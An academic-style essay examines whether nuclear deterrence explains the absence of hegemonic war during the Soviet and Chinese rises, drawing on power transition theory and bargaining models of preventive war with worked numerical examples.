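# Nuclear deterrence and power transition wars

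## The claim that nuclear retaliation prevents wars over rising power

A power transition is the period in which a large, fast-growing state (the rising power) catches up with and overtakes the strongest state in the international system (the dominant power). The dominant power benefits most from the system's rules on trade, territory and diplomacy. Since the 1950s, one school of thought has held that the largest wars happen in these periods. Yet after 1945 the Soviet Union and then China rose against the United States, and neither rise led to a war between the leading states.

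The usual explanation for the peace is nuclear deterrence. He, Paul and colleagues (2026), for example, observe that crises and wars often drove past shifts of power, and they put nuclear deterrence first among the reasons the present is different. If that is right, the peace depends on arsenals that can survive an attack. Anything that exposed those arsenals or blocked their use, as artificial intelligence now might, could weaken the peace.

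### Why a rising power is supposed to be dangerous

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 book *World Politics*. The theory starts from industrialisation, which his encyclopedia article *Power Transition* divides into three stages. A preindustrial country has only potential power, however large its population. In the second stage, factories, cities and a more capable government turn that population into usable strength, and the country's power grows quickly. In maturity its power grows more slowly, and since power is relative, the country loses ground to those still in the second stage. Organski thought automation might give mature states another burst of growth and prolong their lead. Because countries industrialised at different times, one after another upset a hierarchy led by earlier developers.

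In this account, a rising power goes to war only if it is dissatisfied with its place and its peaceful bids for a better one have failed. The United States took over leadership from Britain within the order Britain led, whereas Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union led competing orders. The danger is greatest near power parity, which means rough equality in overall national strength rather than in nuclear weapons. Organski thought unequal power keeps the peace, contrary to the older doctrine that a balance of power does. He also thought the challengers of the previous hundred years had attacked when they were close to parity but still short of it. Later versions of the theory are less strict about which side attacks. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from Marine Corps University, allows for a declining dominant power that strikes to protect its position.

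Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, described the same danger in terms of costs and benefits. Borders, rules and prestige reflect the distribution of power at the end of the last great war, and they stay the same as growth shifts that distribution. The dominant power's position becomes more expensive to maintain, while the rising power finds it easier to change the system. Gilpin argued that this mismatch was usually resolved by a hegemonic war, a war among the leading states that decides who sets the rules of the system. Such wars draw in nearly every state, and the combatants observe few limits on how they fight. His examples range from the Peloponnesian War to the two world wars.

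Gilpin's fullest modern example is Britain and Germany before 1914. By the late nineteenth century Britain had naval and industrial rivals in every region, and its economy was slowing. It could not raise enough new resources, so it cut its commitments. It accepted American primacy in the Caribbean in the 1890s, allied with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. That left Germany, which was building a battle fleet. Neither government would compromise on the naval race, because each feared putting its security in the other's hands. Gilpin counts this distrust as a major reason why a minor Balkan dispute grew into a general war. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, added that each side in 1914 believed it had to fight while it still held the advantage. The case does not fit his theory perfectly, because German leaders worried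 at least as much about Russia's growth as about Britain's navy, so Germany, the rising power in his account, also feared decline relative to Russia.

That fear is the motive for preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. The rising power could promise to behave well once it is strong, but it cannot bind itself to that promise, a difficulty theorists call the commitment problem. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike within hours or days, whereas preventive war concerns a threat years away. Writers on power transitions, including Gilpin, often confuse the two terms.

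### What makes a nuclear force secure

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. It relies on counterforce, which means targeting nuclear weapons and their command system rather than cities. A state has a secure second strike if it can answer any first strike with retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. When both sides have a secure second strike, this is called mutual assured destruction.

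Damage limitation means reducing the harm of retaliation without eliminating it, a middle ground between a disarming first strike and mutual assured destruction. An attacker might destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down some of the rest, but its own cities would still be hit. Counting warheads cannot determine whether the attacker's leaders would accept that damage, because that is a political judgement.

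Survivability is the likelihood that the weapons, and the means of ordering their use, outlast an attack. It has several sources:

- **Silos** are underground launch tubes of reinforced concrete. An attacker can learn where each one is from satellite photographs, so their protection comes from hardness and numbers: someone has to land an accurate warhead close to every one of them.
- **Mobile launchers** carry missiles on heavy vehicles that can leave their bases and scatter. They have little armour. They survive if the attacker cannot find them, and probably not otherwise.
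- **Submarines** hide at sea for weeks at a time and are the hardest launchers to locate. But each boat carries many warheads, so a country with four boats, two of them in port, has less security than its warhead total suggests.
- **Warning** comes from satellites that detect the heat of a launch and from radars that track what follows. An intercontinental missile flies for about thirty minutes. With good warning a government can use that time to disperse its forces, or to launch before the warheads land.
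- **Command** consists of the leaders who may order retaliation and the communications that carry the order. A submarine that never receives the order may as well be on the seabed.

Porter points out in *The Nuclear Revolution* that survivable nuclear forces take time to build, that some states lack the money or expertise to build them, and that a rival's new technology can undo an existing stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and for years afterwards each had a force that a determined attacker might have hoped to destroy. The years before a country's force becomes survivable matter a great deal to the argument that nuclear retaliation prevents wars over rising power.

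### The claim as a chain

Stated so that evidence can count against it, the claim has three links:

1. A power shift creates a motive for war, either for a rising power that wants new rules or for a declining one that wants to stop the rise.
2. Assured retaliation makes war unprofitable at any ratio of power between the two.
3. Leaders on both sides see this, so the shift passes without a hegemonic war.

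The argument depends on its first step, that leaders saw a reason to fight a preventive war, as much as on the others. If nobody in Washington ever saw a reason to fight one against Moscow or Beijing, then there was no such war for the Soviet and Chinese arsenals to prevent, and the peace is little evidence about deterrence.

Most of the theory depends on the second link. Before 1945, leaders could treat war as a gamble they could survive losing. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, Germany could imagine conquering Europe in 1914 or 1939, whereas nobody can doubt how destructive an all-out war between the United States and China would be. Economic growth can pay for more divisions and ships, but it does not make a state's cities safer from missiles. The theorist Kenneth Waltz, whom Porter quotes, concluded that nuclear weapons "negate the advantages of conventional superiority",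 because exploiting that superiority risks nuclear retaliation. By the same reasoning, Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank's explainer on deterrence, argues that nuclear weapons also deter conventional wars between nuclear-armed states, since leaders fear that such wars might escalate.

A deterrent threat works only if the adversary believes the state making it has both the capability and the will to carry it out. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own cities is easy to believe. The claim is weaker when the threat is made on behalf of an ally, and Defense Priorities acknowledges that such promises strain credibility. Gilpin suggested that if nuclear threats over small stakes are not believable, a rising power could take territory in a series of limited wars, none of them worth a nuclear exchange, until the dominant power had lost its position. Proxy wars and civil wars continued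 throughout the Cold War, so the claim can only be about hegemonic war.

"Passes peacefully" is also ambiguous. Monteiro, reviewing a 2014 volume of essays on Gilpin's book, quotes the volume's editor, G. John Ikenberry, as saying that nuclear weapons may leave a rising state with the power to reshape the system but without the opportunity. The old order would then persist peacefully, without a real handover. This would still count as peace in a test of the chain, which depends on whether the leading states fight each other, regardless of who ends up setting the rules.

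The United States had the bomb before either challenger and stayed well ahead in the early decades, so a Soviet or Chinese attack on it, the kind of war Organski had in mind, would have been extremely dangerous for the attacker from the start. But nuclear deterrence of an American preventive war depended on the rising power's own weapons, which were few, exposed and short of range. The early years of each rise are therefore mainly a test of what restrained the dominant power.

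### Three versions of the claim

People who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace disagree about how much nuclear capability that requires. Their answers fall into three versions, which differ about the period when the rising power's force was small or vulnerable.

The *possession* version holds that having any nuclear weapons is enough to deter an attack. Porter notes that some writers hold this view. If they are right, the danger of preventive war ends at the rising power's first test or very soon after it. Pressure in Washington for an attack should have peaked before 1949 in the Soviet case and before 1964 in the Chinese one, then fallen. The number and location of the rising power's weapons should have made little difference.

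The *some-chance* version requires a real possibility that a few weapons get through. Robert Jervis, the theorist most closely associated with the idea of a nuclear revolution, wrote that even a slight chance of nuclear war would deter "all but the most highly motivated adversaries". Suppose the harm from retaliation would be a hundred times what the attacker hopes to gain from the war. A one-in-fifty chance of retaliation then carries an expected loss of twice the gain, so the attack is not worthwhile even though it would probably succeed. On this version, the danger should fade over several years, as the dominant power loses confidence that it can find every bomb. A weapon that can reach only an ally's cities should deter less than one that can reach the attacker's. This version also predicts that officials will ask how many warheads would arrive, and that even a small number will make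 them reluctant to attack.

The *assured-retaliation* version holds that nuclear weapons prevent these wars only once the rising power has a secure second strike. Until then, the dominant power can still hope to win with tolerable losses. By this standard, the Soviet Union would have remained vulnerable into the 1960s, and China for decades. During those years the nuclear balance should have given the dominant power more reason to attack than to hold back, so the peace must have had another cause: allies, public opinion, the prospect of a long conventional war, or luck. If the records show that American leaders backed away because of a handful of vulnerable weapons, this version sets the requirement too high.

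None of the three covers the years before the rising power's first nuclear test. Something other than fear of a Soviet or Chinese bomb kept the United States from attacking in those years, and it may have continued to do so after the tests.

The versions also have different implications for a future technology that exposes submarines and mobile launchers. If possessing nuclear weapons is enough to prevent wars over rising power, the technology would not bring back the danger of such wars. If some chance of retaliation is enough, the danger would return only if the technology worked almost perfectly and leaders trusted it. If peace requires assured retaliation, a much smaller loss of survivability could bring the danger back.

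### Why no single kind of evidence will do

The claim rests on two main cases, the Soviet Union and China, and no one can observe how either rivalry would have gone without nuclear weapons. The cases are also not very independent, because both challengers faced the same dominant power in the same era, with the same memory of two world wars. The Soviet economy never caught up with the American one, so by Organski's theory the most dangerous moment may never have arrived, and China's rise is not over. Some of his successors even expected equality in nuclear weapons to be dangerous in itself.

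A long peace is weak evidence by itself that nuclear retaliation prevents wars over rising power. Organski and Gilpin both describe the century between 1815 and 1914 as one of relative peace under British leadership, and it ended in the First World War. In 1981 Gilpin judged that the pacifying effect of nuclear weapons had "yet to be seriously tested", because the superpowers' confrontations had not directly put their vital interests at stake. More than thirty years later, Monteiro still thought there was too little history to say whether the peace was due to nuclear weapons or to the character of American leadership.

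So the evidence has to come from several kinds of research. Statistical studies can add other pairs of states (dyads), though few of those pairs were competing to lead the international system. Archives can show whether leaders wanted a preventive war and why they decided against it, if someone recorded the reasons. Counterfactual analysis can help assess whether the factors cited in rival explanations would have kept the peace without nuclear deterrence, and engineering calculations can estimate how much of a given arsenal would have survived an attack. Formal models can test whether a shift in power gives rational leaders a reason to fight in the first place, and whether the prospect of retaliation removes that reason.

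## Bargaining models of shifting power with and without secure retaliation

A shift in power does not obviously give anyone a reason to fight, because war is expensive and there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. If two governments agree on which of them would probably win, they could divide whatever is in dispute accordingly, without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) argues that rational leaders fail to reach such settlements for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. The second reason, called the commitment problem, can cause a war even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

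### Why a declining state might attack

In Fearon's model, a rising power and a dominant power divide a prize that renews itself every period, such as territory or control over trade rules. The rising power's chance of winning a war will go up next period and stay there. In each period it proposes a division, and the dominant power accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The argument runs backwards from the future:

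1. After the shift, the rising power will offer just enough to make the dominant power prefer peace to war. The dominant power's prospects in war will be worse by then, so "just enough" will be less than it is today.
2. The rising power could promise to be more generous than that. But no court or stronger state would enforce the promise, and the rising power would gain by breaking it.
3. The only thing it can hand over without asking for trust is this period's prize. At most, it can give up all of it.
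4. If all of this period's prize plus the poor terms to come are worth less than a war today, the dominant power attacks.

Fearon's condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising power's chances of victory now and later, c is the dominant power's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor, which is how much a payoff next period counts today.

As Fearon puts it, the declining dominant power in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining leverage. He also notes the mirror-image problem that the dominant power cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. If it could, its bargaining position would not decline, and it would have no need to fight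 now.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this idea. A rising state cannot credibly promise to take less in the future than it could then secure by fighting. War follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell showed that first-strike advantages can cause war in the same way. A government that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to do so, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

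Powell thought explanations based on private information gave an odd account of some wars. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but the more it learned, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more should have helped Britain find the concession that would satisfy him.

### A worked example without nuclear weapons

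Let the prize yield 1 per period and the discount factor be 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. The dominant power would win a war with probability 0.7 now and 0.5 after the shift, and war reduces its payoff by 2. The rising power makes the later offers.

War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the dominant power. War later would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so the rising power will then offer it terms worth exactly 3. The most the dominant power can get from peace is all of this period's prize plus the discounted value of those later terms, or 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Because this is less than 5, the dominant power attacks now.

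War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. If the dominant power received 55% of the prize in every period, it would get 5.5, which is more than it would get from war. The rising power would get 4.5, compared with at most 3 from a war now. But from the next period on, the rising power could demand 70% and get it, so the dominant power has no reason to believe the 55% deal would last.

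### The argument that retaliation removes the motive

Within months of Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) that the atomic bomb was a weapon for aggressors, as many scientists then believed, only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. An aggressor that faced retaliation would suffer more destruction in victory than any defeated nation had ever suffered, and Brodie thought no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, was enough to deter: "The prediction is more important than the fact." It would make relatively little difference if one side had more bombs.

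Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, explained why this should hold whatever the balance of power. A conventional war is a gamble on close estimates of relative strength, and those estimates are often wrong. Japan's leaders took such a gamble in 1941, hoping that the United States would tire and accept a compromise. An attacker facing nuclear retaliation only has to ask how many cities it might lose, and a rough answer is enough to deter it. Waltz added that the closer a state comes to winning, the more it threatens its opponent's survival, so large victories invite retaliation and small ones are hardly worth fighting for. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his later work, quotes him as concluding that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence.

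Jervis developed the argument most fully in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. In his account, military advantage used to let a state both hurt its enemy and shield its own population, but when both sides have secure second strikes, the stronger side can still hurt its enemy but can no longer protect itself.

All of this depends on the retaliatory force surviving. RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that people in the late 1950s assumed a nuclear stalemate followed automatically from both sides having the bomb. He thought deterrence was achievable, but only with sustained effort and hard choices.

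### Adding retaliation to the example

Suppose that if the dominant power attacks, there is a chance s of retaliation that does it 50 units of damage, five times the value of the entire prize. To the dominant power, war now is worth 5 − 50s and war later is worth 3 − 50s. If the value of war later is negative, the rising power can leave the dominant power with nothing, but no less than that. So the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 3 − 50s) to the dominant power.

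| Chance of retaliation | War now | Best peace | Dominant power's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.7 | Attack |
| 4%, now and later | 3 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 6%, now and later | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 8%, now and later | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 10%, now and later | 0 | 1 | Accept peace |
| Near zero now, certain later | 5 | 1 | Attack |

The motive for war disappears when the probability of retaliation, s, reaches 0.08. The dominant power would attack only if it were more than 92% confident of escaping retaliation. This result is close to the some-chance version of the nuclear peace claim, in which a few weapons that might get through are enough to deter an attack.

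A small risk of retaliation does little to reduce the dominant power's incentive to attack. Raising the risk from zero to 6% only lowers the advantage of war over peace from 1.3 to 1, because the risk also makes a later war less attractive to the dominant power, which lets the rising power demand more. Once these demands have reduced the dominant power's later share to zero, the rising power cannot demand any more, and additional risk only makes attacking less attractive.

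The worrying case is in the last row, where a rising power is building a nuclear force and cannot retaliate yet but soon will be able to. For the dominant power, war now is still worth 5, but peace is worth only 1 because it will soon be unable to threaten war at all. The advantage of attacking has tripled, from 1.3 to 4. The prospect of a secure force therefore strengthens the motive for war until the force exists. Brodie and Waltz both saw this danger. Brodie put a monopoly of the bomb first among the situations in which an aggressor would have least to fear, and Waltz wrote that a nuclear-armed country may be tempted to destroy a hostile country's nascent force.

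### Which results depend on the numbers

The 8% threshold is 4 (the difference between war without retaliation and the worst peace) divided by the harm of 50. If the harm were 500, the threshold would be 0.8%. If it were 10, the threshold would be 40%, and if it were less than 4, even certain retaliation would not prevent the attack. A dominant power that could limit the damage to its cities might therefore find war attractive again even if it could not destroy every enemy weapon.

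The result also depends heavily on who makes the later offers. Suppose the dominant power makes them, and the rising power would also lose 2 by fighting. The dominant power could then keep 7 of the 10 after the shift, so the best peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to it, and it would not attack. Under these rules, war is unavoidable only if the rising power's chance of victory jumps from 0.3 to above about 0.76. When the rising power makes the offers, a jump to above about 0.36 is enough. Real negotiations presumably fall in between, so the first calculation probably overstates how easily a shift in power leads to war.

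In Powell's own version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the two states are patient, war requires the probability of victory to shift by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. When it destroys half or more, the shift would have to exceed 100 percentage points, so no change in the balance of power could make war rational. But this assumes that a war fought today would be as destructive as one fought after the shift, and a rising power that has not finished its nuclear arsenal cannot inflict that much destruction today.

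The last row of the table also assumes that a secure force would let the rising power take the entire prize. Yet the dominant power has nuclear weapons too, and a rival that tried to take everything would risk retaliation. If instead neither side can change the existing division once both forces are secure, and the dominant power keeps 60% of the prize in every period, peace is worth 6 to it. It then has no reason to attack, even while the rising power is still defenceless. With these numbers, the dominant power has no motive to attack whenever it expects to keep more than half. The danger of war as the rising power approaches a secure force therefore depends on whether the dominant power expects that force to protect the rising power or to help it expand. Waltz leaned towards the first view. He argued that a state defending its own territory will usually care more than one trying to annex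 it, and that the would-be attacker knows this.

In *Unfair Fights*, Schub questioned a different feature of Fearon's model, that the size of the shift needed to cause war does not depend on the two sides' initial strength. He argued that fighting a strong country usually costs more than fighting a weak one, and that leaders who dislike risk are most reluctant to fight when the outcome is most uncertain. When the model includes both factors, it takes a larger shift to cause war between near-equals than between a strong state and a weak one. Schub's statistical test on pairs of states that anticipated a shift was consistent with this. The estimated probability of preventive conflict more than doubled, from a baseline of 16%, between a pair as equal as Egypt and Iraq and one as unequal as the United States and Iraq. This is hard to reconcile with power transition theory, which holds that the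 danger of war is greatest near parity.

### Slow shifts

Powell's emphasis on large, rapid shifts creates another difficulty for power transition theory, because economies overtake each other over decades. Krainin (2015) reduced this difficulty by showing that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay.

With the earlier numbers, this can happen when the dominant power makes the later offers and the rising power's chance of victory climbs from 0.3 to 1 in four equal steps. No single step is large enough to cause a war, but the rising power can hand over only one period's prize at a time. Even if it gave up everything for four periods and afterwards kept only what it could get by fighting, the dominant power would receive about 4.75 in total, less than the 5 it would get from war at the outset.

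Even so, economic growth may not usually be enough. A rise from 0.3 to certainty in four steps is drastic, and the slower the shift, the more patient the dominant power has to be for distant losses to outweigh the costs of fighting now.

### When the shift comes from a weapons programme

A government can choose whether to build a bomb, but it can't easily choose to stop its economy growing. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments of this kind, which the threat of preventive war can deter. If a rival can see the programme and would attack to stop it, starting the programme is pointless, so no war takes place. War therefore requires uncertainty about whether the other side is arming.

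In the two-period version of the model, the weaker state chooses whether to invest in a programme, which the stronger state may detect. Suppose that a successful programme would be worth 0.4 to the weaker state and cost it 0.1, and that a preventive war would waste 0.2. If the chance of detection is at least 75%, the weaker state does not invest. If the chance is only 50%, neither state has a single best choice. Never attacking without proof would encourage secret programmes, but always attacking would deter the weaker state from investing, leaving no programme for the attacks to stop.

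By Debs and Monteiro's formulas, the weaker state in this example arms two-thirds of the time. The stronger state attacks whenever it detects a programme, and half the time when it detects nothing. War breaks out in two-thirds of cases, and a quarter of those wars are against a state that wasn't arming. Better intelligence reduces the number of wars and the share that are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a real case of attacking on ambiguous evidence.

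Offering the weaker state concessions not to arm may not work either. The larger the concessions, the more tempting war becomes for the stronger state, since war would remove the weapons programme without them. Debs and Monteiro found that such bargains can fail even when both sides are very patient.

In their model, if a preventive war would harm the stronger state more than the weaker state's programme would, the threat of war is not credible, and the weaker state arms openly and in peace. If a programme succeeds even though a rival knows about it, that is therefore a sign that the rival thought preventive war would do it more harm than the programme.

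In the model in *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), nobody knows when a state will acquire a new weapon. A state that already has the weapon attacks only if the shift in power it expects is large, likely and durable. As an illustration, suppose this state would win a war with probability 0.8 while it has a monopoly and 0.5 once its rival has the weapon too. Suppose also that war costs each side 0.05 in every later period and that the discount factor is 0.9. The state then attacks if the rival's chance of acquiring the weapon in the next period is above about 14%. Below that, it does better to delay the costs of war and keep watching.

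Waiting is risky, though, because the rival may succeed sooner than expected. It also gives the rival a reason to hide its progress even when everybody knows the programme exists. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States let its nuclear monopoly end, even though some officials discussed preventive war. Washington knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but expected it to take much longer. If Bas and Coe are right, American restraint in the late 1940s may partly reflect a bad forecast, so it is weaker evidence that preventive war was unattractive.

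In Bas and Coe's model, war can also break out before either side has the new weapon, if one side expects to lose the race or fears a later war. They suggest that Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the 1967 Six-Day War in this way, though they acknowledge that this reading is controversial. Peace returns in the model once both sides have the weapon, but only because no further shift in power is coming. The same would be true of a non-nuclear weapon such as the musket, so the result isn't evidence that nuclear retaliation has a special effect. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly applies the commitment problem to a race for superintelligent AI.

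### Would anyone actually retaliate?

The models so far treat retaliation as something that happens with a certain probability if weapons survive, but a leader has to order it. The dominant power might destroy most of the rising power's missiles, spare its cities, and hold hundreds of warheads in reserve. If the rising power's leaders fired their last three missiles, they would kill millions of people, restore nothing, and get their own cities destroyed. A purely rational leader might not fire, and an attacker who expected that would not be deterred.

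This is another commitment problem, because the rising power cannot bind itself to retaliate after losing most of its force, when retaliation would be suicidal. In the example, s is the chance that some missiles survive multiplied by the chance that the leaders then fire them. If the chance of survival is 40% but the chance of firing is only 10%, s is 4% and the dominant power attacks.

Waltz reports that Britain kept its nuclear weapons and France acquired its own largely because neither was sure that the United States would risk its cities for Europe. He was more confident that a state would retaliate for an attack on itself. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how people behave under attack and does not follow from the bargaining models.

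The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader does not have to threaten certain suicide. It is enough to take steps that create some risk of a nuclear war that neither side fully controls, through accident, panic, or a local commander's decision. Once fighting starts, that risk exists whether or not anyone would deliberately choose to destroy a city. It can be rational to accept a 5% risk of a disaster that it would be irrational to choose outright. Powell later turned this idea into a formal theory, in which a crisis is a contest over who will tolerate more risk and each side can either raise the danger a little or back down.

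Suppose the rising power would lose 5 units of value in a defeat and 50 in a nuclear exchange. It would accept up to a 10% risk of an exchange to avoid defeat. An 8% risk is enough to deter the dominant power, so the threat works. If the rising power would lose only 3 units in a defeat, it would accept no more than a 6% risk, and the dominant power would go ahead. In this theory, the outcome depends on how much each side cares about the stakes, which is much harder to measure than the number of missiles.

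Some evidence suggests that governments took the idea seriously. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* describes a paper by Schelling on the Berlin crisis that reached President Kennedy. The paper's logic implied that if the West was losing, it should launch a limited nuclear strike on Soviet territory to show resolve and a willingness to share the risk. According to a note on the document by Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy, it made a "deep impression" on the president. The roundtable also points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war, a possibility that makes the threat both frightening and very dangerous to carry out.

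Shared risk does not deter every war. *Putin's Preventive War* lists China's 1950 intervention in Korea among the notable preventive wars since 1945. China, which had no nuclear weapons, fought the nuclear-armed United States to keep American forces away from its border. The intervention shows that a government can accept some nuclear risk when it thinks the alternative is a steadily worsening position. It doesn't refute the claim about great-power peace, because the war stayed limited and was not a hegemonic war.

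Schelling's reply works best for a war that lasts long enough for events to get out of control. A disarming first strike is meant to be over before that can happen. If it destroys every weapon or cuts every line of command, nothing is left that could escape control, however determined the victim's leaders are.

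## Why power transition theorists expected nuclear parity to be dangerous

Some power transition theorists, including Organski, denied that nuclear weapons had changed how leaders decide on war. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) asked whether mutual deterrence occurs. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) built a model in which two states that can destroy each other run a greater risk of war than two states of unequal strength.

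Brodie and Waltz had based their argument on the absolute damage a nuclear war would do. Kugler and Zagare thought that leaders weigh the net gain or loss from challenging a rival, and do so in the same way whether the war would be small or catastrophic.

### The diagram they attacked

Kugler and Zagare criticized a model by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, which they considered the clearest statement of the usual view. The model can be drawn as a graph, with the damage the first state could do to the second on one axis and the damage the second could do to the first on the other. Each government has two thresholds for the damage it would suffer in a war. If the damage would be above the upper threshold, the government will not start a war. If it would be below the lower threshold, war is still an option. Between the two, the government is not inclined to attack, but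 nothing firmly deters it, a condition Intriligator called "jittery deterrence".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thresholds for both governments are 5 million and 20 million deaths. The graph then has three main regions:

- **Neither side can kill 5 million.** Neither deters the other. Each could fight at a bearable cost, so each has a reason to strike before the other does.
- **One side can kill 30 million and the other only 1 million.** The stronger side deters the weaker, but nothing deters the stronger side, so peace depends on its restraint. If it did attack, the war would probably be short, because the weaker side would soon have to surrender.
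- **Both sides can kill well over 20 million.** Each deters the other. Intriligator and Brito called this region the cone of mutual deterrence. Adding weapons here makes peace more secure, because a surplus protects each side against a technical breakthrough by the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union began near the corner of the graph, with few weapons. At first neither could deter the other, and then only the stronger could. On this account, they reached the cone in about 1974, 25 years after the first Soviet test.

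Two states can also leave the cone. If one side builds an effective missile defence, the other's retaliation may no longer do enough damage to deter it, and the two have to cross the unstable regions again. If both build defences, neither can threaten the other with nuclear destruction, and a massive conventional war becomes more likely. Intriligator saw some value in a thin defence, which could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power without weakening deterrence between large ones.

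In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded from the model that an arms race can lead to peace and disarmament can lead to war, depending on where each starts and ends. They thought the growth in the number of American and Soviet weapons in the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely, but that a race to improve the quality of weapons could make crises more dangerous.

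These conclusions depend heavily on the thresholds and the rules for attacking. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, tried several alternatives and found that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would probably not raise the chance of war and might lower it. In at least one of his versions, mutual deterrence might not be possible. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, agreed that different assumptions can produce dramatically different results. Their diagram shows what follows if leaders have fixed limits on the damage they will accept, but it is not evidence that leaders have such limits.

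Kugler and Zagare asked why nobody had attacked along the path to the cone if it was so dangerous. Intriligator and Brito could explain American restraint toward the Soviet Union by saying that the United States was content with the world as it was. But this does not explain the absence of war between the Soviet Union and China, which became bitter enemies while China's nuclear force was still tiny. Anyone who believed that the Soviet Union had to be deterred in Europe could hardly call it content. Kugler and Zagare also did not think that fear of the United States had held Soviet leaders back, since many strategists doubted that Washington would risk nuclear war even for its NATO allies. Luck was therefore the best explanation left under the standard model.

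### Five stages from dominance to overtaking

Kugler and Zagare's own model follows two states as one overtakes the other:

| Stage | Who can threaten whom | Is war expected? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dominant power far ahead | The dominant power can impose its will, and the rising power yields | No |
| 2. Dominant power ahead | The rising power can resist demands but cannot enforce its own | No, because the dominant power is satisfied |
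| 3. Parity | Each can threaten the other, and both will resist | Possibly: either stable deterrence or war |
| 4. Rising power ahead | The rising power can press its demands, and the declining power may resist | Likely sooner or later, if the rising power is still dissatisfied |
| 5. Rising power far ahead | The rising power can impose its will, and the former leader yields | No |

The danger therefore peaks at parity and just after the rising power overtakes the dominant one. Organski originally expected challengers to attack a little before parity. Kugler and Zagare rejected this, partly because Organski's later work with Kugler on past wars had found that challengers attacked only after overtaking the dominant power.

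Kugler and Zagare used a simple game to explain why parity only sometimes leads to war. Each state can challenge the status quo or leave it alone. At parity, each state most wants the other to give way, then prefers the status quo, then war, and lastly giving way itself. If the two states chose only once, each would do better by challenging, whatever the other did. But Kugler and Zagare assumed that leaders think several moves ahead. A leader who expects the other side to resist a challenge foresees war, which is worse than the status quo, so neither side challenges.

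This restraint can break down if a leader is risk-acceptant, which in their model means that he overestimates his own side's strength. At parity he thinks his side is already ahead and expects the other side to back down, so he challenges it. If the other side still prefers war to giving way, they fight a war that neither would have chosen with accurate information.

Each leader can be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-acceptant, which makes nine combinations. If both states are dissatisfied at parity, four combinations are stable, two end with one side giving way and three end in war. If only the rising power is dissatisfied, two combinations end in war. Kugler and Zagare thought most leaders were probably risk-neutral, which would help explain why major wars are rare. They also noted that only about half of past transitions between major powers had led to a major war.

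### A peace that needs no nuclear explanation

Kugler and Zagare's model could explain the years that troubled Intriligator and Brito. It treats the approach to parity as safe as long as the leading state is satisfied. The United States was satisfied because it had largely designed the postwar order and benefited from it. Until about 1974 it also had a nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, which was too weak to force a change. Nuclear deterrence wasn't needed to prevent a war, because neither side was both willing and able to start one.

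Economic output also suggests that the Soviet Union never came close to parity with the United States. In the figures used by power transition theorists, the American share of output fell from 50.0 percent in 1950 to 36.6 percent in 1980, while the Soviet share rose only from 20.1 to 21.8 percent. Most of the share that the United States lost went to other countries. The Soviet economy grew from about 40 percent of the size of the American one to about 60 percent, but researchers in this tradition usually count two states as near parity only when the weaker has at least 80 percent of the stronger's power. If the theory is right about when wars happen, the Cold War never reached the dangerous stage, so its peaceful course is weak evidence about what nuclear weapons would do near parity.

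This is a serious problem for the claim that the Cold War was a power transition made safe by nuclear weapons, but it is less damaging to the claim that nuclear weapons prevented a preventive war. In Fearon's model, a dominant power may attack long before parity because it expects to decline, and no one in Washington in 1955 could know the output figures for 1980. Kugler and Zagare assume that leaders anticipate the other side's next move but not changes in the balance of power, so they exclude the preventive motive in stage 2. A state can be satisfied with the present order and still fight because it expects to lose that order.

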